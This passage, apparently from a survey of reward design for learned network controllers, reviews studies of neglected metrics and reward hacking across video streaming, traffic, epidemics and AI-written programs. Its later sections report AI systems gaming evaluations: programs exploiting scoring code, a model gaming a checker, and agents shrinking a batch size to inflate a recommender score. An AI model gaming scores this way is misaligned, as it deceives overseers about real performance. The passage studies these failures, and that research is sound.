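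If capping bitrates helps others on a congested link, a controller whose reward leads it to raise bitrates should harm them. But Netflix's cap cut bitrates by about a third, so a 1.6% rise like Facebook's would presumably have a much smaller effect, and it might have none on a link with spare capacity. The Facebook, Puffer and Kuaishou papers do not measure the effect on others.

The timing of video downloads can also disrupt other traffic on the same network. In the Netflix talk *Adaptive Bitrate & Congestion Control*, Huang (2025) reported that Netflix's average download speed was 13 times the video's bitrate. Players therefore fetch video in bursts and then pause, and each burst can fill a queue that someone else's game or call also uses. Netflix tested a hand-designed fix that slows downloads to about 2.5 to 3.5 times the bitrate. Round-trip times fell by 19% and retransmitted data fell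 by 50%, while viewing quality improved slightly. In July 2025, Netflix was rolling out the change and YouTube was experimenting with similar techniques.

Smoother downloads don't worsen the viewer's experience, so burstiness is more like the indifferent metrics described earlier than the competing ones. Shorter queues should help everyone who shares them, but the talk gives figures only for Netflix's own traffic.

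Spang and colleagues suggest two ways to measure a total effect without a pair of matching links, which is rare. A company can switch all its traffic on a link back and forth between the old and new algorithms, or compare outcomes as a gradual rollout expands. Both designs substantially reduced the bias in simulations with the Netflix data. Neither covers traffic that the company does not control.

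### Several viewers on one link

Weil, Ringsdorf and colleagues (2024), in *FAIR STREAM*, built a simulator that could support a test for harm to others. Four players share a link, each player's choices affect the speeds the others get, and the simulator records video quality for all of them. The players are a phone, a high-definition television, a 4K television and a 3D video viewer. The 3D viewer needs more than 7.5 Mbps to match the quality the phone gets at about 0.5 Mbps, so equal shares of bandwidth would result in very unequal quality.

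Each player's reward is

α × own quality + (1 − α) × (1 − 2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the four players' recent quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality here includes penalties for stalls and for changes in picture quality. Most of the experiments used an α of 0.25, which puts three quarters of the weight on fairness.

| Controller | Quality | Fairness | Total reward | Average stall (s) |
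|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.9 | 0.21 |
| Simple rule | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85.2 | 0.01 |
| Simple rule, bandwidth divided to equalise quality | 0.85 | 0.90 | 89.3 | 0.02 |
| Always the highest bitrate | 0.11 | 1.00 | 44.9 | 4.69 |

The learned controller earned more reward than the simple rule, but Weil and colleagues say its stalls would make it unusable. They trace the stalls to the fairness term, which is highest when all players have the same quality, even if that quality is terrible. Four players with zero quality each earn 0.75 for the chunk, while the average reward is only 0.64 when three have perfect quality and the fourth has 0.5. Raising α to 0.5 or 0.75 reduced the stalls but did not eliminate them on slower or fluctuating links. Rewarding the lowest quality among the four would remove this particular incentive, since terrible quality for everyone would then score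 worst.

The study calculated the best choices in a simplified version of the problem with constant bandwidth and no buffer. When α rose above 0.5, average quality increased and fairness dropped considerably, which suggests that the two compete. The study did not train a controller without the fairness term, so it does not directly measure the harm from leaving it out.

A direct test of harm could run all four players on an old controller in the same simulator, then switch some of them to the new one and compare the other players' viewing quality before and after the switch. The congestion control experiments measured harm this way, but used throughput instead of viewing quality.

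### Learning the reward from viewers

Designers could also learn the reward from people's ratings instead of choosing its terms by hand. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for a controller called Jade in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*. They used an existing set of 1,350 streaming sessions, each rated by 32 viewers. Some viewers gave much higher scores than others for the same video, so the researchers trained the reward model only on which of two sessions a given viewer had rated higher.

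A neural network given the picture quality, bitrate and stall time of seven chunks predicted these preferences correctly 75% of the time. The best weighted sum was correct 67% of the time, and the one used to train Pensieve was correct 61% of the time. The network therefore captures something about viewers' experience that the sums miss, perhaps the order in which good and bad moments occur.

The reward does not measure effects on other people sharing the link, because the viewers rated only what they saw and the network's inputs describe only their own sessions. Even if the network predicted those ratings more accurately, the reward would still not account for a neighbour's video call freezing.

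The neural score also had faults that the weighted sum did not. When picture quality was held very low, the score sometimes rose as stalling increased. A controller trained on it alone spent 4.1% of the time stalled. Huang and colleagues therefore began training with a weighted sum and shifted towards the neural score as the controller's choices became more settled. The resulting controller, Jade, scored 8 to 38% higher than earlier algorithms on slower simulated networks, but this comparison used the same neural score that had helped to train it. No viewers rated Jade's sessions, so the gain could partly reflect errors in the score.

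## Evidence from outside communication networks

Few of the network studies trained the same controller with and without a particular metric in its reward and reported results for both. Researchers in other fields have come closer to that experiment, first with simulated roads, epidemics and patients, and more recently with programs that language models write to raise a score.

### Nine faulty rewards

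Pan and colleagues, whose classes of reward error were described earlier, tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks. The controller drives some of the cars on a highway, sets how strict social distancing is during an epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flies the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a faulty reward, then judged it by a fuller reward that represented what people want.

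They repeated the training with neural networks whose number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. A larger network should find better ways to raise the faulty reward, and the experiment shows whether the true reward rises or falls as the faulty reward increases.

| Task | Fault in the reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
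| Road traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces game score | No | No |
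| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine faults did harm. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size, because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. When the reward was average speed, small networks let cars merge onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp.

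A hypothetical example shows why that earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars have a kilometre to drive. If one of them merges and all 20 travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25 and the average journey takes 40 seconds. If that car waits on the ramp for 300 seconds while the other 19 travel at 30, the average speed rises to 28.5. The average time also rises, to about 47 seconds, and the waiting car has still not arrived. The distant phone in the airtime example lost its service for the same reason.

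The results for acceleration and lane changes are harder to explain. Both rewards contained the right terms but gave one too little weight, yet only underweighting lane changes did harm. Pan and colleagues give no reason. The theory suggests that a policy sacrifices an underweighted metric only if that improves something else. Changing lanes may get a car through a bottleneck sooner, while accelerating hard in dense traffic may gain little, but the experiment did not test this.

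Political cost is the clearest omission of the nine, because the rest of the epidemic reward was unchanged. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before people could see much sign of disease. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward penalizes such early restrictions as politically costly.

The Riverraid reward favored surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and it did not include the game score. Larger networks still scored more points, even though they shot less, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. Survival and score improved together in this game, much like the mean and the 99th percentile in the textbook queue.

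The "No" entries in the table mean only that enlarging the network did no harm. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid policy for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The study also compares larger networks with smaller ones trained on the same faulty reward, not with networks trained on the true reward, so it measures the effect of stronger optimisation more directly than the effect of the omission.

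The group also tested three detectors meant to spot bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Measuring the omitted metric, where possible, looks like the better check.

### Later work on the same tasks

These simulations have become standard tests. For example, the 2026 paper *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses both the traffic and the epidemic task. Later studies have confirmed the main result and revised parts of the account.

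Pan and colleagues found that most of their faulty rewards correlated positively with the true ones, except average speed in the merging task. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) revised this exception, finding that average speed tracks commuting time when the cars drive in an ordinary way. The policy trained on average speed nevertheless earned less true reward than typical human driving. The correlation depends on whose driving produced the data, so a network operator who checks a proxy against logs from the old controller learns little about how well it will track the true objective under the new one.

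*Correlated Proxies* also defines reward hacking relative to a baseline policy, so a policy is judged by whether it does worse than that baseline. Operators ask a similar question before replacing a controller, which is whether the new one would do worse than the current one.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) reversed the reward in the insulin task. The original reward counted health risk but ignored the cost of treatment, and larger networks ran up higher costs. The new reward favoured low cost, and the policy harmed the patient's health. Because favouring either metric worsened the other, the results are good evidence that the two compete.

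Their remedy learns a correction to the reward from judgments about which of two complete runs is better, one from the trained policy and one from a reference policy, so nobody has to name the missing metric. Policies trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference policy in all four tasks tested, though in the insulin task much longer training eventually made the result worse again. The judgments came from a computer with access to the true reward. Human judges would have to notice the harm themselves, which Jade's raters could not do for other people's traffic.

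### Waiting at junctions

A road junction resembles a shared network link because several queues compete for the same space. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) calls fairness between queues "largely-overlooked" in traffic control, although several learned signal controllers do score it, for instance through the longest delay or the spread of delays.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, Islam and Li (2025) simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go and human drivers follow them. Their reward subtracts a penalty for uneven queues. They measured starvation as the longest unbroken period in which cars on some approach waited more than 60 seconds on average. An earlier learned controller with no fairness term left an approach starved for 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of self-driving cars. With 90%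 self-driving cars, the new controller reduced starvation by 63%, to about 140 seconds.

Ordinary traffic lights did worse than either learned controller, starving at least one approach for the entire 500 seconds measured. The controller that ignored fairness therefore improved on the system it would replace, but the new controller did much better still. That further improvement cannot be attributed to the fairness term alone, because the new controller also received warnings about conflicting traffic and a penalty for risky moves.

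### Neglecting a metric or inflating a score

Reports about language models that write code often use "reward hacking" for two different faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common definition: a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. This covers both a program that does its task well but harms something the score omits and a program that raises the score without doing the task.

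An independent measurement of the scored quantity can usually distinguish neglect from exploitation. In the merging example, the average speed did rise, so the policy neglected the car on the ramp. If the score rises but a second measurement finds no improvement, the program has exploited the score. A designer can address neglect by adding a metric or a limit, while exploitation requires a better test.

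*AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed scores from gaps in the training environment that let an agent bypass the challenge. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, since the score and the environment together define the task. Neglect falls under flawed scores, but so do many exploits, so this distinction does not identify which cases are evidence about omitted metrics.

CloudCast, a task of moving data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible, produced a clear exploit. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, had language models write programs for it, with a score of

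1 / (1 + cost in dollars).

The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, equivalent to a cost of $99. Some programs scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below $66, but they had not made data any cheaper to move. They got these scores because they tried to use the scoring code instead of planning transfers from the information provided. The researchers discarded every score above 0.015, a rule that would miss a slightly inflated score and would also reject a real breakthrough.

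AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. Its users often met the same problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Some programs earned high scores by exploiting loopholes in the code that checked them. An automatic reviewer caught familiar loopholes before a run started, but new ones kept appearing, and users described closing them as a lot of work. Some users added separate metrics as cross-checks.

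These experiments provide little evidence about neglect, since a mathematical construction has no other users to harm. They do show that even experts find it hard to specify a score. The mathematicians typically could not fully describe their objective at the start, and worked it out by running and revising experiments. One mathematician's score gave no credit for near misses, so the search had nothing to guide it, much like the slice controller in its "unlearnable region".

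Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, asked language models to write programs that fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. The task has one metric, so there is no other metric to neglect. With a checker switched on, the more capable of two models gamed the evaluation in about 8% or 17% of its programs, depending on the set-up, and the weaker model never did. This fits the pattern that Pan and colleagues found with larger networks, but it comes from two runs of each set-up on one task, and it concerns exploitation of the evaluation rather than neglect of unscored effects.

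In *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents redesigned the part of a Google recommender system that finds candidate items for each user. They produced both a real improvement and an exploit. The exploit came in one session when the agents cut the batch size from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, which raised the score because the right item had fewer wrong items to outrank. Staff noticed and reversed the change.

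In the main session, the agents raised the offline ranking score by about 20%. In a later test on live users, satisfaction was 3.77% higher, unique content was up 7.44%, and new items reached people sooner. The agents had not been optimising these live measurements directly, so this looks like another case of outcomes outside the score improving. The evidence is limited, though, because the paper lists only three live results, without error margins, and acknowledges that live tests often reveal trade-offs that offline tests miss.

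### Programs written for the average

The clearest recent evidence of neglect comes from *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026), a study that changed only the score. In it, a language model wrote programs that decide which requests a GPU server should admit to a batch. Capacity is limited, requests arrive one at a time, and the program has no information about how many more will come. The baseline admits requests in order of arrival.

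The researchers used the same model, search method, training data and budget for every score compared here. They ran each search five times and tested the programs on recorded traffic from later days. The last column of the table covers the 5% of request streams on which a new program does worst relative to the baseline.

| What the search scored | Average gain | Streams served worse | Worst 5% of streams |
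|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Average over the worst 5% | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

Programs written to maximize the average score rejected low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. Better requests did arrive on long streams, but short streams ended with capacity unused. This barely affects the average, since a 9.2% loss on one stream in 20 lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Adding difficult streams to the training data did not help while the score remained an average, and the share of streams served worse rose to 10.4%.

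Here, protecting the worst streams cut the average gain by more than half. The size of the original harm is uncertain because results varied widely across the five searches that scored the average.

Changing the score in the same way gave a different result when the programs packed virtual machines onto as few physical machines as possible. Programs written to improve the average also improved the worst 5% of cases by 3.93%, so leaving those cases out of the score did no harm. Scoring them directly raised their improvement to 4.92% and increased the average gain by 14%. In a third task, placing servers near their clients, programs written to improve the average made the worst cases 0.65% worse.

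Karimi and colleagues found that as language models improved, the differences between the more elaborate search methods shrank, but the choice of score still had a large effect.

Running time is another metric that such searches may neglect. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for valid inputs on which 30 AI-written systems programs did worse than the human-written originals. They found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 involved running time, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 poorer solutions. The crashes and poorer solutions look more like failures on unfamiliar inputs than neglect of a metric. The counts don't measure how often a weakness would matter in practice, since one bad input is enough to establish it.

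One task was to place language models on a cluster's GPUs. The score measured pressure on the most burdened GPU and did not include how long the program took to run. One search replaced a 45-line program with a 456-line one that tries many placements and then repeatedly tests swaps. Another produced a program whose work grows with the square of the number of GPUs, while the original's grows linearly. If demand changes while such a program is still running, the cluster is left with an outdated placement.

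When Zhou and colleagues penalised candidates for the weaknesses they had found, the final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their benchmark gains shrank. Some ended up close to the human-written version. This would be expected if part of the original gain came from worsening metrics outside the score.

A limit that applies only during training may not hold afterwards. Karimi and colleagues rejected any program that exceeded its time allowance on the training data, yet many of their server-placement programs exceeded it on new data. Recording the other metrics throughout takes comparatively little effort. In a search for faster tensor calculations, *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026) optimised one measure of speed at a time and tracked the rest.

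### What carries over to networks

The highway merge, the road junctions and the GPU server most closely resemble network control because each has several users sharing a limited resource, and a score that is largely an average or measures one participant's own progress. In all three, a controller can raise its score by making someone wait. The insulin task has only one patient and circle packing has no users, so they are weaker evidence about fairness between flows.

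Network designers also have some advantages. A base station can measure each user's throughput, although an Internet sender cannot, while political cost is a matter of judgement and a recommender's designers have to infer satisfaction. Network designers can run the same simulated traffic through controllers trained with and without a fairness term, but nobody can rerun a real epidemic to compare policies.

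Most learned network controllers are also small and can take few kinds of action. Aurora can only change its sending rate, so it cannot tamper with its scoring code, which a language model that writes programs might do. It could still gain reward from a fault in its simulator, as some of the Riverraid policies did when a bug held the plane still and they kept collecting reward for survival.

A controller's small size is less reassuring when the concern is neglect of unscored side effects. In the merging task, the policy that Pan and colleagues trusted to behave acceptably had one hidden layer of four units, while Aurora has hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Network sizes are not directly comparable across tasks, but the harmful behaviour evidently did not require a network close to the size of a language model.

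Language models are also starting to help write small controllers. ReForge, described earlier, uses them to revise the rules by which video players choose a bitrate. The evidence on AI-written programs applies directly to such controllers, including the risk that a program with a better score runs more slowly.
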